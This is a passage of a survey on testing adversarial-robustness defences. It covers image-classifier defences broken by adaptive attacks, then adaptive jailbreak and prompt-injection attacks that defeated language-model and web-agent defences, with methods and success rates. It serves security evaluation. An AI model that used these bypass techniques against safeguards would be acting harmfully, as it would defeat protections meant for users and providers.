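Some designers have tried to give an image classifier a secret key. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) divided each picture into small square blocks and used the key to shuffle the colour values within each block. They trained the classifier on shuffled pictures and shuffled each new picture the same way before classifying it. They assumed an attacker might know the algorithm and the weights, but not the key.

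A block of 4 × 4 pixels contains 48 colour values, which can be arranged in 48! different orders. If the provider chooses an order completely at random, the key has about 203 bits of entropy, well above the 128 bits of a common cipher key.

The designers couldn't scramble the pictures as thoroughly as a cipher would, because the classifier still had to recognise them. On the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, an undefended model was 95% accurate. Shuffling within 4 × 4 blocks reduced accuracy to 92%, and shuffling within 16 × 16 blocks reduced it to 76%. An earlier defence that shuffled the whole picture was only 65% accurate.

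AprilPyone and Kiya cited the conditions Carlini and colleagues had set, and said a provider could replace the key by retraining the model. Retraining is a slow way to change a key. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, none of six attacks on the 4 × 4 version succeeded more than 5% of the time. They also tried adaptive attacks with guessed keys, including one that averaged across 30 guessed keys, and reported that the defence held.

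Two years later, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended by block-wise shuffling from 97% to 0% without finding the key. They had the classifier's weights and training pictures, as the threat model allowed. They kept the weights fixed and trained a substitute for the shuffling step to turn ordinary pictures into inputs that the classifier labelled correctly. They then ran gradient-based attacks on the substitute and the classifier together, and the resulting pictures also fooled the real system. A longer key wouldn't have made this attack harder, because the substitute didn't have to reproduce the secret order.

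Rusu and colleagues proposed their own keyed defence. It trains a small network to reproduce each picture's colours, starting from random weights set by a 64-bit key. The classifier receives some of that network's internal values instead of the pixels. Its ordinary accuracy was 93%. Under their substitute attack, accuracy fell to 35% when the attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, and to 61% when the limit was a Euclidean distance of 0.5. They avoided claiming that the classifier was robust.

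They also tried 100,000 random keys on this defence. With a wrong key, the classifier was still right about 30% of the time on average and 57% with the best one, whereas random guessing would score 10%. Cryptographers would consider a cipher broken if it revealed this much to someone with the wrong key.

In testing the two keyed defences, AprilPyone and Kiya also assumed that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key, as did Rusu and colleagues. Many real attackers do see it. If an email provider applied a secret key to incoming mail, every spammer who sent a message would get a verdict produced with the correct key. The spammer could then search for the boundary between accepted and blocked messages without knowing that a key existed. These tests therefore don't show whether such a defence withstands an attacker with query access. Carlini and colleagues had this attacker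 in mind when they wrote that queries must not reveal the secret.

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) acknowledged that adaptive attacks could get past the earlier shuffling defence. Their new version takes a published model and retrains only its first and last layers on shuffled pictures. Retraining takes one pass through the training data, so the key is much easier to replace. They did this with five keys and chose one at random for each picture, which adds about 2.3 bits of secret randomness per picture.

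Adaptive attacks on ImageNet succeeded between 7% and 15% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 80% to 72%. The attacker in these tests also knew less than before, because the provider now kept the retrained layers secret as well as the keys. The attack that Rusu and colleagues had used needs the weights of those layers. The researchers prepared the adaptive attacks on a separate version of the system, like one an attacker might build, and wrote that the defence needed further testing against such attacks.

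### Keyed defences in 2026

Designers still use secret keys, and some now test their defences against attackers who know everything except the key. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fujitsu detector that rounds every colour value up or down to a nearby prime number, using a secret bit for each value to choose the direction. On a scale of 0 to 100, for example, 38 becomes 37 or 41. The detector compares the rounded picture with the classifier's internal representation of the original, because an adversarial change tends to affect the two differently.

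For a CIFAR-10 picture, the secret is 3,072 bits long. The detector was more than 95% accurate at telling adversarial pictures from clean ones on 12 of 13 standard attacks. An attacker who knew the design but not the bits then averaged over their possible values to look for changes that would affect both representations in the same way. This reduced accuracy to between 84% and 90% on three sets of pictures, so even a secret of this size gave only partial protection. The designers ran these tests themselves. The paper's proofs concern the geometry of the two representations and don't show that an attacker would need the secret bits.

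*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) makes a more modest claim about its key. Its defence against attackers who tamper with a model's weights secretly reorders and rescales the model's channels so that the most sensitive weights are hard to find. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, or about 296 bits. The paper nevertheless disclaims cryptographic secrecy, because statistics from the running model may reveal which group a channel belongs to. It claims only that the key makes the attack require more work.

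A provider also has to decide where to keep the key. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which an attacker has planted a backdoor and wants to hide its key from a defender who can read the model. If the model works without outside help, the key must be either in the input, where the defender can see it, or in the weights. The paper argues that a backdoor learned from poisoned examples can't keep a key hidden in the weights, although someone who writes the weights directly might be able to hide one there. A provider that expects its model file to leak therefore has good reason to store the key elsewhere, as AprilPyone and Kiya did.

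A defence could also rely on computational hardness, as ciphers do. Adversarial examples would still exist, but finding one would take more computing power than any attacker has. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues imagined a similar defence, with a decision boundary for which even someone with complete knowledge of the learner couldn't feasibly find the few inputs worth attacking. Garg and colleagues (2020) made a theoretical case that robust learning could rest on hardness. Rusu and colleagues found this case convincing, but wrote in 2022 that building such a classifier for a practical task, such as recognising images, was still an open problem.

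## What happened to image-classifier defences when attackers knew the design?

Between 2017 and 2020, four studies re-tested published defences for image classifiers against attackers who knew how the defences worked. Most of the defences failed, many of them completely. The later researchers could often reproduce the designers' original results, but the designers had tested their defences with attacks that didn't suit them.

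### Ten detectors

By 2017, researchers had mostly failed to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, so some tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject, at each of the three levels of knowledge described in the first section. They used the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10.

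For each picture x, their attack looks for a changed version x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′)

The attack minimises the squared Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures plus a penalty, weighted by c, that falls to zero once the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. It therefore looks for the smallest change that works. A good defence should force the attacker to make large, visible changes.

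One method added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to the ten digits and trained the network to use it. The network detected 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about the extra label. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the network with eleven labels. It succeeded every time, and the average distance between the original and altered images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

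An attacker who knew the method but not the weights could train a copy on the other half of the training data. Attacks prepared on the copy fooled the real network 98% of the time, the same rate as with no defence, and the changes to the images were only 4% larger. The detector had worked because attackers didn't know it was there, and keeping its weights secret added almost no protection.

Other methods left the classifier unchanged and added a separate detector, which gives a positive score to inputs it considers adversarial. To attack both at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function with an extra "adversarial" label, whose score is the classifier's highest score multiplied by one plus the detector's score. If the classifier's highest score is 10 and the detector's is 0.5, the extra label scores 15 and the function outputs "adversarial". If the detector's score is −0.5,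 the extra label scores only 5, so the function outputs the classifier's chosen digit. An input that this function labels as the wrong digit has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector.

One detector relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial MNIST digits. The difference came from the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in normal digits and which ordinary attacks change slightly. The researchers found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

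The detector that was hardest to fool ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected pictures on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack made this defence look much stronger than it was, because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then looked for pictures that fooled many fixed versions of the randomised network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be five times as large as without the defence, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken".

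Against a fully informed attacker, five of the ten methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, six did much worse than their designers had reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. Other researchers misread these results as a reason to test defences only against unaware attackers, as the first section describes, and Carlini and colleagues now discourage citing them that way.

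### Gradient masking in one dimension

Many of the defences that followed relied on gradient masking, often by accident. A simple filter might give a number x the score 3 − x and block it if the score is above zero. The attacker starts at x = 0.5 and may use any value up to 4. The slope of the score is −1 everywhere, so the attacker knows to increase x and gets through at x = 3.

The designer now changes the score to

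3 − ⌊x⌋

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. The graph becomes a staircase: the score is 3 for every x from 0 up to 1, then 2 until x reaches 2, and so on. The slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges. A gradient-based attack that starts at 0.5 computes a slope of zero, stays where it is and reports failure, however long it runs. Yet the new filter blocks exactly the same inputs as the old one, and everything from 3 upwards still gets through.

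An attacker with only black-box access does better. Starting at x = 0.5, this attacker tries one unit on either side and gets a score of 4 at x = −0.5 and 2 at x = 1.5. The score falls as x rises, so the attacker moves to 1.5. Two more moves of the same kind lead to x = 3.5, where the score is 0.

An attacker with white-box access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so when a black-box attack beats a gradient-based one, the tester's gradient-based attack was poor. The defence is at best as strong as the black-box result suggests, and a better attack may show that it is weaker still.

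An attacker who knows the design can also compute the score with the staircase and choose a direction using the slope of the old line, 3 − x.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking even in models that are differentiable throughout.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. The attacker knew the classifier's architecture and weights and how the defence worked. If the defence used random numbers, the attacker knew their distribution but not the values drawn. The researchers altered images only within the limits set by each defence's designers.

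The designs of seven of the nine defences masked their gradients, an effect the researchers call obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
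| Randomly switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The permitted changes differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the row changes in steps as the value rises. The designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's output, but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

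The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The designers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a strong one. Their own results had suggested this weakness, because adversarial examples prepared on a different model lowered accuracy further, to 67%.

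Random resizing and padding hides the gradient differently, because the gradient for one random size may be useless for the next. The designers had tested the defence with an attack on a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a larger attack as "computationally *impossible*". Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, the averaging method from the previous section, with fresh random draws at each step. Accuracy fell to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

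PixelDefend cleans each picture before it is classified. The cleaning takes a long series of calculations, over which the gradient shrinks towards zero. The attackers ran the cleaning step as normal, but computed the gradient as if that step left the picture unchanged.

Defense-GAN survived in part because its search was imperfect. It is meant to replace each picture with the nearest one that a second network can generate. The researchers found adversarial examples among the pictures that network can generate, which would have defeated a version that always found the nearest picture. The real search often altered those examples, so the researchers had to use another attack, which worked only 45% of the time.

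### Defences that hid their weakness from the test

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They use the term "obscurity to an attack" for the gap between a model's true worst case and what that attack finds. To expose this gap, they often used an attack that needs no gradients. The attack randomly raises or lowers each colour value in a picture by a small amount, makes a second picture with the opposite changes, and compares the model's loss on the two. Averaging many such comparisons gives an estimate of the slope of the loss.

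| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 36% | about 1% |
| Denoising network (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47% | 47% |

The denoising network had won a competition in which the attackers didn't know which defence they faced. Its designers' "white-box" test used attacks prepared on the classifier alone, without the denoiser. But the denoiser has usable gradients, so Uesato and colleagues treated it and the classifier as one network, ran projected gradient descent on it, and reduced accuracy from 75% to 0%.

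They also tested a detector that flags pictures to which a second model assigns low probability. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal pictures, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an unaware attacker and none from an informed one. The informed attacker added the picture's improbability to the quantity the attack minimised, which produced adversarial examples that scored as more probable than the original photographs.

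Four of the defences were also among the nine from ICLR: PixelDefend, random resizing, adversarial training, and the group that includes JPEG compression. The two research teams shared no members and got almost the same results.

### Thirteen defences, most with adaptive tests

Designers responded to these studies by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none of the defences examined in 2017 had been tested this way, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues asked whether the better testing had produced better defences. They attacked thirteen recent defences, twelve for images and one for speech, with knowledge of the architecture, the weights and any other necessary details, and got past all thirteen.

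The table shows the CIFAR-10 defences for which they gave directly comparable figures.

| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | 57% | 44% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, as a detector | 30% | 11% |
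| Asymmetrical adversarial training, as a classifier | 55% | 37% |

The designers of k-winners-take-all deliberately masked the gradients. Their defence keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values are kept, so the loss has flat stretches with sudden jumps. The designers' black-box tests used only attacks prepared on surrogate models, which typically succeed less than half the time. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the general slope of the loss by averaging across 20,000 small random changes to the picture. The model they broke had also been adversarially trained, and it would have been far more robust without k-winners-take-all.

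Several of the designers' adaptive attacks were more complicated than the attacks that eventually broke their defences. Some designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering whether it suited their own. Three of the papers had no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues say that their attacks only required choosing better among known techniques. They also warn against using these attacks as templates, because for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

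### An adaptive evaluation, step by step

One of the thirteen defences is a detector that adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the classifier's scores change more than they should. Its evaluation shows how such tests proceed.

The attacker could change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 levels out of 255, and knew everything about the defence except the fresh noise. The designers claimed that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks under this threat model.

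Next, the tester identifies the assumption behind the defence, which here is that noise affects adversarial examples differently from normal pictures. That is true of the examples that standard attacks produce. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops at the classifier's decision boundary, where a little noise can change the label. An attack that makes the largest change allowed leaves the classifier unusually confident. But an attacker who knows about the detector can aim for the same confidence that normal pictures produce.

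The tester then turns that idea into an objective that covers the whole system, detector included. Tramèr and colleagues took a normal picture of a different class and changed the original until its scores matched. If z(x) is the list of scores for picture x, and t is the normal picture, the attack minimises

‖z(x′) − z(t)‖²

The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of attempts. When the researchers averaged the attack's objective over random noise, the detector caught none, which was below its rate of false alarms on normal pictures.

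A poor objective can make an attack a bad test of a defence, even if its search is perfect. Asymmetrical adversarial training has one detector for each class, and its designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool all of them. The defence uses only the detector for the predicted class, so the attack was harder than necessary.

After running an attack, the tester checks that it ran for long enough. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed. The designers' own test of the ensemble diversity defence used ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which reduced the classifier's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per picture reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack then fooled the classifier on the remaining pictures.

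An attack should also succeed more often when it is allowed to change the picture more. With no limit, it should always succeed, because the attacker can swap the picture for one of something else. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every colour value by half its range. A change that large can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, used the same check to find a fault in its own tests, in which one model still seemed to be 16% accurate when the attack could set every pixel to any value.

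Finally, the tester compares the results, picture by picture, with those of attacks that don't use gradients. These should succeed on very few pictures where the gradient-based attack fails. Randomised defences are an exception, because they often defeat current gradient-free attacks too. For those, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers first. If the attack fails even then, the tester has probably made a mistake.

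Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues say that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every item on their longer checklist, while some of the strongest known defences don't.

### What has held up

Among defences without a proof of robustness, adversarial training has held up best. In the version that Athalye and colleagues tested, each round of training uses projected gradient descent to find inputs that are harmful to the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels them correctly. This directly reduces an estimate of the worst-case loss defined in the second section.

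Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that the designers of adversarial training had claimed for it. Uesato and colleagues also tried their gradient-free attack on it, because a model can learn to mask its gradients during training, though they didn't expect this defence to hide weaknesses from the test. The gradient-free attack left 51% accuracy, compared with 47% for the gradient-based one, and only 0.2% of the pictures resisted the gradient-based attack but not the gradient-free one, as should happen when the gradient-based test is sound. Cascade adversarial training also kept its claimed accuracy, but that accuracy was much lower.

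Defences have improved slowly since then. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, tests them with AutoAttack, an automatic combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024, in the ranking for attacks that change each colour value by up to 8 levels. *Auto-ART* (2026) used ten of them in its experiments, with accuracy under attack ranging from 43.21% to 70.69%. The best of the ten still gets about three in ten pictures wrong under attack, while an undefended model is about 95% accurate on the same task when it isn't attacked.

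The ranking depends on an automated test, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool can fully evaluate every defence. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the same thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that the hand-made attacks broke completely. The ranking's figures are therefore upper limits on true accuracy. They are probably closer to the true value for adversarially trained models, whose gradients are usually informative, than for defences with unusual designs.

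Researchers still build on adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to it and reports better results under AutoAttack, with a modest loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still works poorly with larger models, protects against only the kind of change used in training, and makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures. Also according to that paper, no current defence combines practical robustness, proofs and scalability well enough for builders of systems that handle both pictures and text. Randomised smoothing provides proofs, but only for small changes.

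New designs still fail in familiar ways. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from a network's internal layers for a picture at several noisy resolutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found severe gradient masking in this defence. Standard adaptive attacks cut its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

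Re-testing takes skilled people a lot of time, and some researchers hope to automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break published image defences by themselves. The paper describes judging a defence's robustness as difficult even for experts.

### Did researchers only attack the weak defences?

Published attacks could make defences look weaker overall than they are, because successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones and researchers may choose targets they expect to beat. Carlini and colleagues counted about one re-evaluation paper for every ten defence papers in 2019. Each re-evaluation can cover several defences, but many defences had probably never been tested independently.

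This objection has less force against the two earliest studies, because neither team could pick out the easy targets. Carlini and Wagner tested the methods from the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues tested every defence at one conference that met their criteria. Between them, they broke 17 of 19 defences at least partly. One of the 17, the method based on distances to neighbouring inputs, was a borderline case because its designers said they hadn't intended it as a defence.

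Uesato and colleagues chose which defences to test, and expected all of them except adversarial training to have hidden weaknesses. But they tried to pick strong examples, including the two highest-scoring entries in the competition. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that had passed review at leading conferences and that illustrated different ideas, and they reported on every one they had selected. Their thirteen breaks show that designers' own adaptive tests often miss serious weaknesses, but we can't infer from them what share of all defences would fail.

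Defences described as broken also had very different results. Under attack, an adversarially trained model was 43.9% accurate with Mixup inference and 42.5% without it, so the defence added very little to adversarial training. Another of the thirteen defences, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture, kept 15% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that its model was somewhat robust. They say that some of the techniques they attacked may still have value if properly tested.

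Attackers also make mistakes. The results in an early version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues were wrong because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the defence's limit. The published figures come from the corrected version.

Carlini co-wrote three of the four studies, so they are not fully independent. But Tramèr and colleagues offered their adversarial examples to the designers of all thirteen defences, and the designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked.

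## Does the same standard apply to language models with secret weights?

The researchers who broke the image-classifier defences usually had the classifiers' weights. The companies that run the leading commercial language models keep the weights secret, so an outsider can only send text and read the reply. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the same standard should still apply to these models, mainly because some of the most successful attacks never used the weights.

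In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model do something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. Injections do the most damage when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as sending messages or clicking buttons.

A provider can try to hide four things:

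- The weights. Outsiders have extracted parts of some commercial models, but not a whole one.
- The system prompt, which fails the test for a good secret because the model's answers reveal what it forbids.
- The filters, which are separate programs that check messages on their way into or out of the model.
- The filters' thresholds. An attacker learns a little about these whenever the service blocks a message.

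Designers still differ in which attackers they test against. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites each prompt by a rule before the model sees it. The paper distinguishes an attacker who doesn't know there is a defence, one who knows its type, and one who knows the exact rule. The experiments reuse fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against the first of these attackers, and the paper claims no robustness against the last. The threat model is clear, but the paper doesn't show how well the defence would work once an attacker learned the rule.

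### Twelve defences re-tested

Nasr and colleagues argue that the testing of language-model defences in 2025 was worse than that of image-classifier defences a decade earlier. Most designers reused a fixed list of old attacks or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues re-tested the 12 defences mentioned in the second section to show how much these tests had missed.

It considered three levels of access: white-box access, black-box access that includes the model's scores for possible outputs, and black-box access to the text alone. The researchers drew on four families of attack:

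- Gradient-based attacks, which they used on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for progress.
- Search, in which a language model keeps revising the most promising earlier attempts.
- People, who competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

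| Defence | How it works | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
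| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a hidden dummy task and compares its actions | 95% |

The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these figures. They mostly followed each designer's own test procedure, so the tasks and the definition of success vary from row to row.

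The researchers ran Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on the same tasks with the same four models, so the two can be compared more closely. Each cell below gives the success rate of a static attack, then that of the search attack.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |
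| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |

The paper highlights a rise in attack success against these two defences, from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injections. The static attack succeeded only 5% of the time against that model with no other defence, so Spotlighting accounts for little of that low rate. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack always failed, with or without a defence, so it couldn't show whether either defence helped. The search attack did show an effect, as its success rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. The researchers believe that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't show it.

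The researchers assumed that the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than any attacker has, as with ciphers, but not if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. Their search attack also needed few queries. It was limited to 800 per scenario, and where it succeeded, the median was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. This weakens the reply a provider might make, that needing a day on a cluster would put off many criminals.

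The search attack also worked against systems with secret weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and Google's Model Armor filter are all proprietary, and the attack relied on their outputs. The researchers did help the attacker by passing back the detectors' confidence scores, which a real service needn't reveal.

The contestants knew less than the automated attacks in one respect, because the organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was in place and disguised the models' names. They could still watch the agent's reasoning and actions. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them, but it was run only once, whereas hundreds of people took part. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

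The study left out one promising kind of defence, in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material. Injected text then comes too late to change which actions the agent takes, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues note that such agents can do fewer kinds of task. Their results are strong evidence against defences based on prompts, extra training and detectors as they stood in 2025, but not against every design.

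Some of the tested defences also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard's relatively good result may partly reflect how much it blocks.

### How much does knowing the defence add?

Unlike a static attack, an adaptive attacker usually knows how the defence works and can try again. Most studies combine these two advantages, but the tests of MELON on Llama 3.3 70B separated them. The static attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% with access to the paper and the implementation. Repeated, guided attempts therefore added 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the defence added another 19.

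Knowledge mattered more in a study of attackers who already had the weights. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small open models. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. For two of the defences, they also tried attacks optimised against the same agent with no defence.

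| Defence | Agent's model | Attack optimised without the defence | Attack optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for improbable text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both attackers had the model's weights, so most of the gain of 26 to 52 points probably came from taking the defence into account. The comparison is imperfect because the attack on the filter also used a different search algorithm. Adapted attacks weakened detectors even more. One detector trained to recognise injections caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

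Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone and acknowledged that a combination might be stronger. They also gave the attacker the detectors' weights and the exact prompts, which outsiders wouldn't normally have for a commercial service.

Some jailbreak detectors read the model's internal values, which only the provider can see when the weights are secret. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four of these detectors, and one of their own called MTK, against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the detector. They count an attack as successful only if it jailbreaks the model and escapes detection. For example, the attack on HiddenDetect jailbroke Llama 2 in 81% of cases and the detector caught 4%, so the combined success rate is 0.81 × 0.96, or 78%.

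| Detector on Llama 2 | Ordinary jailbreaks caught | Adapted jailbreaks caught | Jailbreak succeeds and escapes detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% |

On Vicuna, the four older detectors caught none of the adapted attacks, which succeeded 88% of the time on average. Adapted attacks succeeded 13% of the time against MTK.

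MTK follows a prompt through the model's layers and checks how the prompt ranks at each layer among known harmless and harmful prompts. Ranks change in jumps and have no usable gradient, so the strongest attack in the study used a smooth substitute for them. Designers of image-classifier defences of this kind often failed to find the best attack, which is a reason for caution here. An independent attempt to break MTK would be more convincing than its designers' own.

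The attackers in the tests of these five detectors also have the weights, which makes them stronger than those a commercial provider normally faces. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate of today's risk to a closed service, but a fair guide to what could happen if its weights leaked.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares three attackers who each control a pop-up on a page that a web agent visits. The unaware attacker uses a fixed pop-up. The adaptive attacker knows how the defence reaches its decisions, but not its weights, and gets up to ten tries with feedback. The transfer attacker reuses pop-ups prepared against a different agent and never queries the target. An attack succeeds if the agent takes the final harmful step, such as downloading a file, before the defence raises an alarm.

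The researchers used two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent receives only screenshots, while a browser agent also receives a list of the buttons and boxes on the page. Each cell gives the unaware attacker's success rate, then the adaptive attacker's.

| Defence | Browser agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots | 16%, 81% | 24%, 78% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70%, 74% | 61%, 88% |
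| In-context defence, which shows the agent examples of caution | 91%, 95% | 37%, 70% |

With no defence, the fixed pop-ups succeeded 89% of the time against the browser agent and 92% against the computer-use agent. Most of the other defences barely lowered those rates, so an adaptive attacker had little to gain. SnapGuard had looked like the best defence by a wide margin. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the page was, and the adaptive attacker could change the page's appearance. The study doesn't show whether the knowledge or the ten tries contributed more to the adaptive attacker's results, because the attacker had both.

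The transfer attacker did nearly as well. Pages prepared against an agent running one model succeeded 97% to 98% of the time on that agent, and on average 84% to 95% of the time on agents running two other models behind the same defences. All three models were fairly small, and the study doesn't show how well the pages would work on the leading commercial models.

A persistent attacker can break a defence even with only black-box access. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks that continued for 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a 200-round test would have passed them. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That is the best result for any defence in these studies, though it concerns information leaks,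 which are easier to check for than many other harms.

### What outside testers are given

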